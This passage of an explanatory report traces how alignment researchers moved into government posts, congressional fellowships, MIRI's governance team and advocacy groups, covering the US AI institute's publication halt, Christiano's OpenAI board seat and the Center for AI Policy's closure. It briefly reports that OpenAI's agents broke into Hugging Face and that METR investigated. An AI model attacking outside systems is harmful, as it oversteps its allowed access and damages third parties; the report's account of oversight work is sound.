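In May the White House told the institute to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, the week after Trump signed his order on testing advanced models, Cairncross and other officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. The staff kept testing models and sharing results with other agencies. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence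 and thought the order had given a new group work that the institute was already doing. OpenAI sided with the institute and talked to officials about preserving its powers.

The June order dealt mainly with hacking, and some secrecy there can be sensible, because a detailed account of how well a model breaks into computer systems could help the wrong people. But the halt applied to the institute's model assessments in general, from which the public and other researchers had also learned how different companies' systems compared. The explanation for the halt has also become less convincing, because officials finished the order's testing framework in August and the institute had still not resumed publication three months later.

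The halt removed one of the job's attractions for researchers who had come from nonprofits or universities. Nicholas Carlini had left Google DeepMind because its approval process made publishing too hard. The institute's staff now faced a stricter rule, and their government jobs did not exempt them from it.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. His reasons aren't public. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*). In April the department had called Fall "the next Director" without indicating that the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier, also became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

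### Closer to the White House

In October a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. He attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Nobody has disclosed the three names, so it isn't known whether Christiano is among them.

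On 8 November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News described a looser arrangement, in which the institute's officials were to report informally to a White House office. It isn't clear whether this was an earlier stage of the same plan, a weaker version of it or a separate instruction. In any case, the institute formally stayed in the Commerce Department while the White House took more control of its work. Cairncross, who may supervise the three officials, was one of the people who stopped their publications.

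The institute's budget is $10 million a year, no more than the sum Schumer announced in 2024, when models could do much less. The $160 million grant to Irving's new nonprofit would fund the American institute for 16 years. OpenAI, which the institute tests, has urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. Frontier developers may well prefer a small technical office with no legal powers to an intelligence agency.

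Meanwhile, testing has become harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers need to examine every step, which takes more work per model than marking a list of answers.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, doubted that the government knew what it wanted from its testers. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, he asked what role they would have if the largest companies were also setting up internal teams and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can't dismiss a government body as it can an outside evaluator. But the companies let the institute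 test their models voluntarily, so they could limit its access, as they could an outside evaluator's.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Christiano stayed through both renamings and every change of director. His title changed from head of AI safety to senior technical adviser, but it is unclear when this happened or whether he lost any authority as a result.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board and a member of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. In the announcement, which came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that the committee's job was more challenging than ever.

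He did this without leaving the government. The foundation describes him as a current adviser at the institute and says he will recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal from evaluations also keeps him from testing Anthropic's or Google's models, presumably because a bad result for a competitor could help OpenAI.

The recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but it takes away most of the job the government hired him to do, designing and running tests of frontier models. He can presumably still advise on standards, how developers should reduce risks in general, and other questions that don't involve a particular model. An office that may have only a dozen or so staff has lost the use of one of its most experienced testers. The British institute is stricter, according to Joseph Bloom, who says its staff can't have significant conflicts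 of interest at all.

Christiano may still have more influence on safety at OpenAI than he had from Washington. The company could ignore the findings he reported as a government tester, but he now sits on the board of the foundation that controls the company. How much influence this gives him depends on whether the committee is willing to stop a release that the business wants, and by late 2026 he had not been on it long enough for anyone to know.

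### Why one stayed and the other didn't

| | Paul Christiano | Collin Burns |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Head of AI safety, below the director | Director |
| Appointed | April 2024, under Biden | April 2026, under Trump |
| Links to developers | Left OpenAI in 2021 | Came from Anthropic; earlier at OpenAI |
| Reported objectors | NIST staff | White House officials |
| Reported objections | Effective altruism, rushed hiring | Anthropic, senior officials not told |
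| Outcome | Still an adviser in September 2026 | Out after four days, according to the Washington Post |

Both appointments took people by surprise, and the objectors in each case complained partly about that. But the objectors had very different powers. NIST's scientists could only threaten to leave, and Raimondo could ignore the threat, while the White House could remove Burns in an afternoon.

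Christiano's lower rank probably helped him. A director speaks for the institute, deals with Congress and the companies, and draws the attention of the president's staff, while someone below that level can do technical work for years without most of the White House knowing his name. Timing helped him too, because he was already in place when Trump returned. Once the plan for mass dismissals had passed, an official who wanted him gone would have had to single him out. Burns, by contrast, needed the administration's approval at the height of its quarrel with his last employer.

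Burns's employer seems to have mattered most. The people who spoke to the Post named Anthropic as the problem, and his earlier time at OpenAI apparently bothered nobody. Five months later Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's parent body and kept his government post, so the administration evidently didn't object to company ties in general. But Christiano was an adviser who had promised to stay out of all testing, while Burns was to be the director, so the White House might still have rejected a director from OpenAI.

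The two jobs also posed different risks to a researcher considering a move. Christiano had left OpenAI three years before he entered government, and he took a technical post below the level that presidents usually care about. Burns gave up his stock and his home to take the more powerful job before he could know whether the White House would let him stay.

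## Who went into legislatures, executive offices and other public bodies?

Few alignment researchers became legislative staff. The clearest case is Serena Booth, who studied how people specify what an AI system should do and then worked on AI policy for a US Senate committee. In Britain, David Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", joined a public research funder and built a programme around his own approach to AI safety. Most technical people who entered American government through fellowships had worked on other things, such as Mars rovers, supercomputers or cryptography.

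Paul Christiano and Collin Burns were already well known in their field when the Commerce Department hired them. A researcher without that reputation or political contacts can instead apply for a fellowship, in which a nonprofit selects technical people, pays them and helps them find a temporary job in an office that wants their expertise.

### The main fellowships

Three American programmes take people with no political experience. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years. TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has a fellowship for scientists of all kinds, and in 2023 it added a "rapid response" group to advise Congress on AI. According to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a comparison of the three, applicants must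 be US citizens or have the right to work without employer sponsorship. This excludes many foreign researchers at American companies and universities.

| Programme | Number of fellows | Later jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 15 in the first cohort, 20 in the second, 35 in 2026 | Over 90% of alumni in full-time policy or government roles |
| TechCongress | 130 by late 2025, then 15 in 2026 | 35 of the 130 became congressional staff |
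| AAAS rapid response AI group | 6 in 2023–24 | No total available |

Horizon's 90% and TechCongress's 27% measure different things. Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government, including jobs at think tanks. The TechCongress figure, from *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), covers only people who became congressional staff, not those who went to agencies. Both programmes use these numbers to attract applicants and donors, and neither number shows how long people stayed.

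Congress seems to want more fellows than it gets. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who was an AAAS congressional fellow, recalls that the 36 fellows in her group had about 90 openings to choose from.

### From application to placement

Horizon fellows start work about a year after they apply. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for fellows starting in the summer of 2027. Applicants had until 30 August 2026 to answer written questions. Horizon then interviews candidates, checks their references and gives them a short paid work test. It plans to make most offers by the end of November.

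From January to March the new fellows train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyse policy, and they finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they look for a host. They choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all find a placement.

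Once the placement begins, Horizon pays the fellow a full-time salary and benefits. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies. A fellow with a doctorate or at least three years of relevant experience gets $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Senior fellows start at $190,000, and junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, start at $78,000. The host office directs all of the fellow's work.

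In 2023 the standard salary was $105,000. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and ran Horizon, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. A first term lasts 12 months, or six for junior fellows. Fellows and senior fellows may get a second term, but must then find a permanent job. Having a year or two to impress an employer is a considerable advantage for someone with no political background.

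A year is a long time for a researcher who expects dangerous AI within three years. The AAAS moved much faster in 2023. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) says she had a panel interview on 15 August, received an offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. Horizon has since opened its own rapid-response fellowship for executive offices, but it is for people who already have policy experience.

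### What a fellow does in the Senate

Wagstaff spent 2023–24 advising Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. She had worked on machine learning for space exploration at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for almost two decades, so she is not an alignment researcher, but her account shows what the job involves. She analysed AI bills, met companies and constituents, trained the office's staff to use AI, and looked for ideas that both parties might support. She also handled bills outside AI, on NASA, commercial space and aviation.

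Wagstaff drew up a list of possible AI laws for Kelly to choose from, then developed the chosen ideas with colleagues. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have the Commerce Department run a national campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. Kelly and a Republican, Mike Rounds, introduced it in July 2024. A House version followed in September, but neither became law before that Congress ended. In May 2025, after nearly two years of work by several offices, members reintroduced it, combined with another bill on AI education.

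Wagstaff's list of what the 118th Congress of 2023 and 2024 enacted on AI includes a pilot scheme for refuelling aircraft and a prize for watermarking AI output, but she found no regulation of AI. Alignment researchers who want to draft rules for frontier models would probably find this discouraging. She still thinks that individuals can have a large influence and that members of Congress want to get things right.

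### Serena Booth

Booth was in the same AAAS group and had just finished a doctorate at MIT on reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour during training so that it learns to do whatever raises the score. She studied how experts write these formulas, which textbooks usually treat as given, and found that the experts make systematic errors (interview with Brown University's computer science department, Brown CS, 2024). A system can follow a faulty formula perfectly and still do something nobody wanted, so this is alignment research in the ordinary sense. On the Future of Life Institute's *Serena Booth* page, she describes this kind of problem as "central to AI safety".

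Her reasons for moving were very different from Geoffrey Irving's. She calls her interest in policy "a slow burn" that began when she worked at Google, before her doctorate. Parents had complained that a search for "dinosaurs" didn't bring up the pterodactyl, which is not a dinosaur. The complaint raised the question of whether Google should give people the wrong answer because they expect it. This question was minor, but she came to think that larger questions about how people get information needed policy. In the interview she doesn't mention timelines or a race between companies.

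Serena Booth worked on AI policy for the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs from 2023 to 2025, according to her Berkman Klein Center profile. Her policy work has dealt with AI in high-stakes housing and banking decisions. Her research was relevant because a model that rejects mortgage applicants for bad reasons may have been given the wrong goal, but the policy work had little to do with superhuman systems escaping control.

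Booth also kept up her research. In *Building Human-AI Alignment*, a talk she gave as a Senate fellow, Booth (2024) presented evidence that experts write reward functions badly. She spent part of 2025 on a fellowship at Berkeley and then became an assistant professor at Brown. Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives An NSF CAREER Award For Inferring AI Specifications* (2026) reports that she has won a federal grant to continue the same line of research and is expanding a summer school on AI policy. Her case suggests that working in politics need not end a technical career, although she had a faculty job waiting for her.

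### How many other fellows had done safety research?

No programme publishes a count of these researchers. The first Horizon class is the easiest to check, because Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving, published short biographies of all 15 fellows. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Only one, Hadrien Pouget, had a background close to technical safety research. He had researched machine learning at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and he went to a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment. Ten fellows chose think tanks, three went to agencies and two to Congress. One of the two in Congress had helped the Energy Department use its supercomputers, and the other had advised start-ups on selling to the government.

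Booth is the only one of the six AAAS fellows whose known work is clearly safety research. Eoghan Stafford came from governance research at the Centre for the Governance of AI. If Pouget is counted, which is generous, the two groups had two safety researchers among their 21 fellows, one of them in Congress. These are the earliest groups, so the share may have risen since. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists an engineer who had worked on medical imaging and an architect of cryptographic systems at LinkedIn, neither of whom came from an alignment team.

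A few younger people have backgrounds closer to alignment research. Michael Gerovitch, an intern on a House science subcommittee, studied interpretability and robustness at MIT and had earlier interned at NIST, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Michael Gerovitch* page. He was still finishing a master's degree, so he is a newcomer rather than an established researcher who moved into government.

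Fellowships probably attract few established alignment researchers because the work is so general. A senator's office needs someone who can explain chips, copyright and chatbots, and a good engineer with broad interests may do this better than a specialist in debate or interpretability. Researchers can also advise Congress without working there. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, whom the author found surprisingly open-minded, though he admits that staff are supposed to be nice to visitors.

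None of the three fellowships places people in state legislatures. By mid-2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier models, has a master's degree in computer science, but he had worked in the software industry, not in safety research.

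### The White House

The White House's best-known AI advisers came from policy and business. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden, had directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, who oversaw policy on technology and national security for Biden, had founded CSET, and he later ran RAND. President Trump's advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan came from venture capital.

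Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked for the government, which reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The arrangement used the same 1970 law as the Horizon fellowships, but taxpayers bore the cost. It lets academics serve without resigning, but it is much more useful to people officials already want than to researchers unknown in Washington.

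### The EU AI Office

In Europe, researchers have helped write rules for AI developers. The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to supervise the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce severe risks. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission could start fining them in August 2026, and neither safety institute has comparable powers.

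The Act leaves most of the technical detail open, so the office asked independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had turned to AI safety, was one of the chairs. Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the only frontier AI researcher in Britain's technology department, was a vice-chair. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the law.

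Bengio and Rajkumar worked on the code as outside experts, not as Commission officials. Alignment researchers can therefore sometimes influence binding rules without a full-time government job. However, the code's drafters can't decide how strictly the office enforces it, which may matter more than the wording.

### Dalrymple and ARIA

Dalrymple, who had worked on technical AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, joined the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) as a programme director in 2023. The British government created ARIA to support ambitious projects that other funders might reject, and the agency gives its programme directors a lot of freedom. The job was unusual because it let Dalrymple fund the research he believed in. He designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do.

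Suppose an AI system has to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification that sets the highest probability they will accept of a failure such as a blackout. The AI then proposes a plan, along with a proof that the plan meets the specification according to the model. A much simpler program checks the proof and blocks the plan if the proof fails, so the engineers don't have to understand or trust the AI.

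The proof is only as good as the model and the specification. A plan could pass every check and still cause a blackout that the model didn't account for. Booth found that experts regularly write bad reward functions, which are a kind of specification. The approach looks most promising for well-understood systems such as power grids. It is much harder to see how anyone would specify safe behaviour for an assistant that can do almost anything on the internet.

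Dalrymple kept working on the same subject when he changed employers, as Irving did at the British institute. But Irving advised the institute on the many subjects it needed help with, while ARIA built a programme around Dalrymple's idea. ARIA's approach gives a good idea far more money than its author could raise alone, but it also makes the programme depend heavily on one person's judgement.

### The dispute over donor-funded staff

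In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senator Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, described the donor as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

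Critics objected partly to secrecy and conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not draft laws in which their backers had an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman, thought Horizon's role as an intermediary helped hide the donor, and he called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

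Another critic, Berkeley AI researcher Deborah Raji, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the largest companies, because few others could afford to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University said Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest, so its choice of subject mattered a great deal.

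Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. It said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs. Senate offices said that senators made their own decisions and that senior staff supervised the fellows.

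Politico had found an August 2022 document that undermines part of this defence. The document said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that candidates need not share any particular worldview. The first class fits the second statement fairly well. Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness and went to a group that studied equity in government technology. Krystal Jackson had worked on bias in AI and had organised for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that later briefed Congress on AI and civil rights.

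The charge of secrecy is weaker than it sounds. Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' names, backgrounds and placements, and Politico found the former OpenAI employee's history on Horizon's own website. But Zwetsloot did not tell Politico how much of Horizon's current money came from Open Philanthropy, and the amount was large. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the gift could have paid for more than four such years. Horizon had other donors, but this one would have been hard to replace.

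The laws Congress has passed since then don't support the fear that long-term risks would crowd out everything else. Congress never enacted licensing, and one of the few restrictions it did enact addressed the kind of present harm the critics cared about. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 bans publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Nobody can tell whether Congress would have done more about bias or privacy without the fellows, but it was passing very little AI legislation of any kind.

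Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other organisations, including the AAAS, also paid for congressional fellows. But Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave substantial support to the AAAS group that included Booth and Wagstaff, and those companies had a more obvious financial interest in AI law than Moskovitz did. Stretton's rule would exclude most of these fellows, so Congress would have to pay for its own experts or rely even more on lobbyists.

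### Fellows and appointees after 2025

The dispute returned in 2025 with different critics. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, focused on limits to chip exports, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow. He had also introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Someone close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows were sceptical of export controls.

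By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. Having fellows with both parties was useful when Republicans won the Senate and the White House. TechCongress also works with both parties. One of its 2025 fellows worked for the Democratic minority on the Senate homeland security committee, and another, Rahul Hebbar, worked for the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both became full-time congressional staff that year.

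Republicans took control of Booth's committee in January 2025, during her fellowship. Brown had announced her appointment three days after the November election, so she must have arranged to leave before anyone knew the result.

The change of president was harder on people in permanent or senior posts than on fellows, who already had fixed end dates and salaries from outside the government. Former fellows who had just become federal employees were usually on probation, like most of the US institute's staff, and political appointees could expect to leave with Biden.

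Fellowships in the executive branch continued under Trump. By 2026, Horizon had alumni at the State Department and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. But fellows do what their hosts ask, and the hosts' priorities had changed. Hebbar and at least two of the Horizon fellows in the Examiner's article worked on export controls, which were closer to the administration's concern with China than to alignment.

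Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped fellowships like his would become "no longer necessary" because government would have its own experts. In 2026, Transformer argued that Congress should build that expertise and rely less on fellows and company briefings. In its job notice *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service described its 2026 cohort as its largest yet.

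## Why did others choose think tanks and advocacy groups?

Most of the first Horizon fellows chose think tanks over government offices. Some alignment researchers made a similar choice without a fellowship. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, moved most of its effort into policy and public communication. Outside government, people could publish what they wanted, criticise companies and officials by name, and propose laws that no ministry would yet support.

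The freedom to publish mattered more as time went on. In June 2026, when the White House told the US institute to stop publishing its assessments of models, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published five papers. The team had also criticised the institute openly. Its *Research* page includes its September 2024 comments on the institute's misuse guidance. The team asked for the guidance to stress the uncertainty of testing and use "less optimistic language". A researcher employed by the institute would normally have had to make that point in private.

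Outsiders had much less access, however. Green-Lowe, the last director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote in 2025 that even professional evaluators have little bargaining power, because no law requires companies to hire them. Many get only a preview version of a model and too little time to test it. Think tanks and campaigners usually get even less. They also can't see classified test results, and no company has to do what they say. These gaps matter less for work on chips or legislation than for testing new models, which may be one reason MIRI and the Center for AI Policy concentrated on the former.

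### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research.

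Two estimates explain most of his pessimism. In a statement to a US Senate forum, Bourgon said that solving alignment might take several generations of research. But in a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was 9 years away. (The mean was 14.6, partly because one person said 52.) Anyone who accepts both estimates has to conclude that the research will come decades too late unless somebody delays AI. The first estimate matters more, because a researcher who also expected AGI in nine years, but thought five years of research could make it much safer, would have had a good reason to continue that research.

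MIRI's record probably influenced that first estimate. Its former research leader, Nate Soares, wrote in December 2020 that the programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". One organisation's failure doesn't show that other methods will fail, but MIRI thought most of the field was either working on other topics or assuming away the hardest parts of the problem.

Bourgon's other reason was political. Until 2023, MIRI had considered an international halt so hard to achieve that even a poor chance of a technical solution looked better. Then TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide moratorium, which was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer opened the Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of.

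MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to set up an "off switch", the legal power and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to.

One staff member dissented in the notes to Bourgon's statement. They thought MIRI was better at research than at politics, and should do technical work that supported regulation, such as safety standards. MIRI took up part of this suggestion when it set up the Technical Governance Team that year. The staff member also expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within three years. No substantial federal regulation passed in that time.

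MIRI cut back its alignment research but did not stop it at once. In December 2024, a member of its communications staff said in a forum reply to Roko that MIRI still did some, "though much less than before". Soares and Yudkowsky, its two best-known researchers, now worked mainly on explaining the danger to the public. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) listed both men among the seven or so full-time members of its communications team.

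### The Technical Governance Team

The team does technical research for governance, and its stated mission does not include alignment, advocacy or informing the public. Between March 2024 and September 2026 it published 15 papers and eight sets of comments on government or congressional proposals. Six of the eight sets came out in 2024, and none after May 2025. The team may still advise officials in private, but its published work has shifted from improving American rules to working out how countries could enforce a halt.

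The most ambitious example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, countries would restrict the training of new models and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could still run existing models and use powerful chips for other purposes, such as physics simulations. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they say that the political will for it does not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

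Such a treaty would be worth little if countries could cheat without anyone noticing. Suppose a country says that its data centre only answers questions with an existing model. Inspectors could take a recorded question, run the same software on their own machine and compare the answers. But different chips and set-ups round numbers differently as they calculate, so the answers may not match exactly. If inspectors accept a near match, a cheating country can hide information in the small differences.

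Naci Cankaya showed that most of this variation comes from how the developer set up its hardware and software. Once inspectors know the setup, they can reproduce the result exactly, even on different hardware. The paper won the best paper award at a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the team's contributions.

Another of the team's papers describes a problem with the team's own treaty. Governments hope to spot large training runs by watching for large groups of chips, but a developer could divide the work among many small sites connected over the internet. Robi Rahman used published experiments to simulate how well this would work. He found that less than $4 billion of hardware, at sites too small for regulators to track, could exceed 10^26 calculations, the highest threshold in any current regulation. A government or large company that badly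 wanted a frontier model could afford that. He concluded that regulators would also need to track chips, limit unregistered hardware and encourage whistleblowers.

None of this research requires access to an unreleased model, and much of it needs the same skills as alignment research. Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author, had done independent alignment research through MATS in 2023. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, he then managed four research teams working on interpretability and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear.

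### Other routes out of research

Thomas Larsen moved from research to advocacy and then to forecasting within about three years. MATS's *Thomas Larsen* page says he joined its programme in summer 2022, continued his research at MIRI, and left to found the Center for AI Policy. He had done contract work for OpenAI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen* page. He now forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its widely read scenario *AI 2027*. His technical career had lasted only about a year when he turned to advocacy, so he gave up much less than Paul Christiano or Geoffrey Irving did.

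Thomas Woodside took a more conventional route. According to CSET's *Thomas Woodside* page, he did research on machine-learning safety and security at Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety, then became a Horizon junior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where he worked on research grants. Moves to RAND are less well documented. MATS lists it among its alumni's employers but does not name anyone who went there. An established institute offers a researcher experienced colleagues and credibility with officials, but it is unlikely to let a junior fellow call for a halt to AI in its name.

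Other researchers founded organisations. Beth Barnes led the testing project that became METR, whose founder and several researchers came from frontier developers, according to Transformer. She is a borderline case because the project was already running in 2022. METR has more access to AI companies than most outsiders, and in 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. But it needs the companies' cooperation for such work, which campaigning groups such as David Krueger's Evitable do not.

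| Person | Technical work | Outside post | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Scher | Alignment research through MATS | MIRI's Technical Governance Team | First author of the draft treaty |
| Thomas Larsen | Alignment research at MIRI | Founded the Center for AI Policy | Left before it closed; joined the AI Futures Project |
| Joe Kwon | Interpretability research at MIT and Berkeley | Center for AI Policy | It closed in 2025 |
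| Thomas Woodside | Safety research at Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Fellowship ended |
| Beth Barnes | Worked at a frontier developer | Founded METR | METR investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026 |

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Much of the original team left soon after the center made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined to write legislation, took over as director. By January 2025 he had ten staff, including several with long experience in Congress.

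They held 406 meetings with congressional offices in about two years. Three offices accepted their edits to draft bills, though none of those bills passed. The center was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who was buying synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe thought it "pretty insane" that no other organisation had endorsed it.

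In April 2025 the center rewrote its main proposal to suit a Republican Congress. Companies would have to pay private auditors to check their most advanced models, and a small government office would review the audits and could block a model's release. Victims of an AI disaster that caused at least $1 billion in damage could sue. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but it doesn't let the government block a release. Green-Lowe thought auditors could speak freely only if the government had that power.

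By then the center had been closed for more than a year. In spring 2025 Green-Lowe warned that it would have to shut within 30 days unless it found more money, and in June *The moratorium fight continues*, a newsletter by Transformer, reported that the center had closed.

In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member explained fairly candidly that the center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. People familiar with the funders convinced him that these mistakes mattered more than he had first thought. It is a little surprising that a group founded by a technical researcher lacked technical expertise, but Larsen had left and most of its later hires came from politics, law or communications.

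The author also blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy. He roughly estimated that direct advocacy receives about $20 million, or 2.5%, of the $800 million that donors and others spend on AI safety each year. His 90% confidence range for that share was wide, from 1% to 15%, because funders don't publish all their grants. Donors worry that clumsy lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, whereas a bad research paper mostly wastes money.

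American tax law makes the shortage worse. Donors to a charity such as MIRI can deduct their gifts, but the charity can do only limited lobbying. The Center for AI Policy had a different legal status that let it lobby freely and endorse candidates, but its donors got no deduction, and many foundations can't give to such groups at all.

### Were outside posts safer?

The Center for AI Policy closed because of a shortage of donors, though a change of president could not have closed it. The US institute, which many people expected the Trump administration to gut in early 2025, outlasted the center. Working outside government therefore protected researchers from political risk but exposed them to funding risk. Collin Burns lost his government post within days because of White House politics, while the center's staff had at least a few weeks' warning that they might lose their jobs.

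MIRI was in a stronger position, though it too came to depend on a few donors. At the end of 2024 it had enough reserves to last just over two years. A year later it tried to raise $6 million and got $3.4 million, nearly half of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also supported the Center for AI Policy. Dustin Moskovitz then gave it $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

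Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, made that gift to an organisation that wants governments to stop Anthropic's main work. This counts against a theory that some readers raised when the Center for AI Policy closed. They suspected that donors with money in AI companies, such as Moskovitz, were reluctant to fund pressure on those companies.

Other advocacy groups grew or kept going. The Alliance for Secure AI launched in the same week that Transformer reported the center's closure. By September 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had the largest team lobbying on AI safety in Washington. The Center for AI Safety, which began as a research group, had registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Its political arm was working on ways to verify where chips are.

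This growth created few openings for alignment researchers. Americans for Responsible Innovation recruited people with traditional policymaking experience, and a former Defense Department official leads lobbying at the AI Policy Network. The center's former staff member found that most safety advocates had more than ten years' experience, and that more than ten fellowships trained people for research but none trained them for advocacy. A researcher who wanted to leave alignment in 2025 would have found it easier to join a team like Scher's than to become a lobbyist.

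### Quiet advice or a public call to halt?

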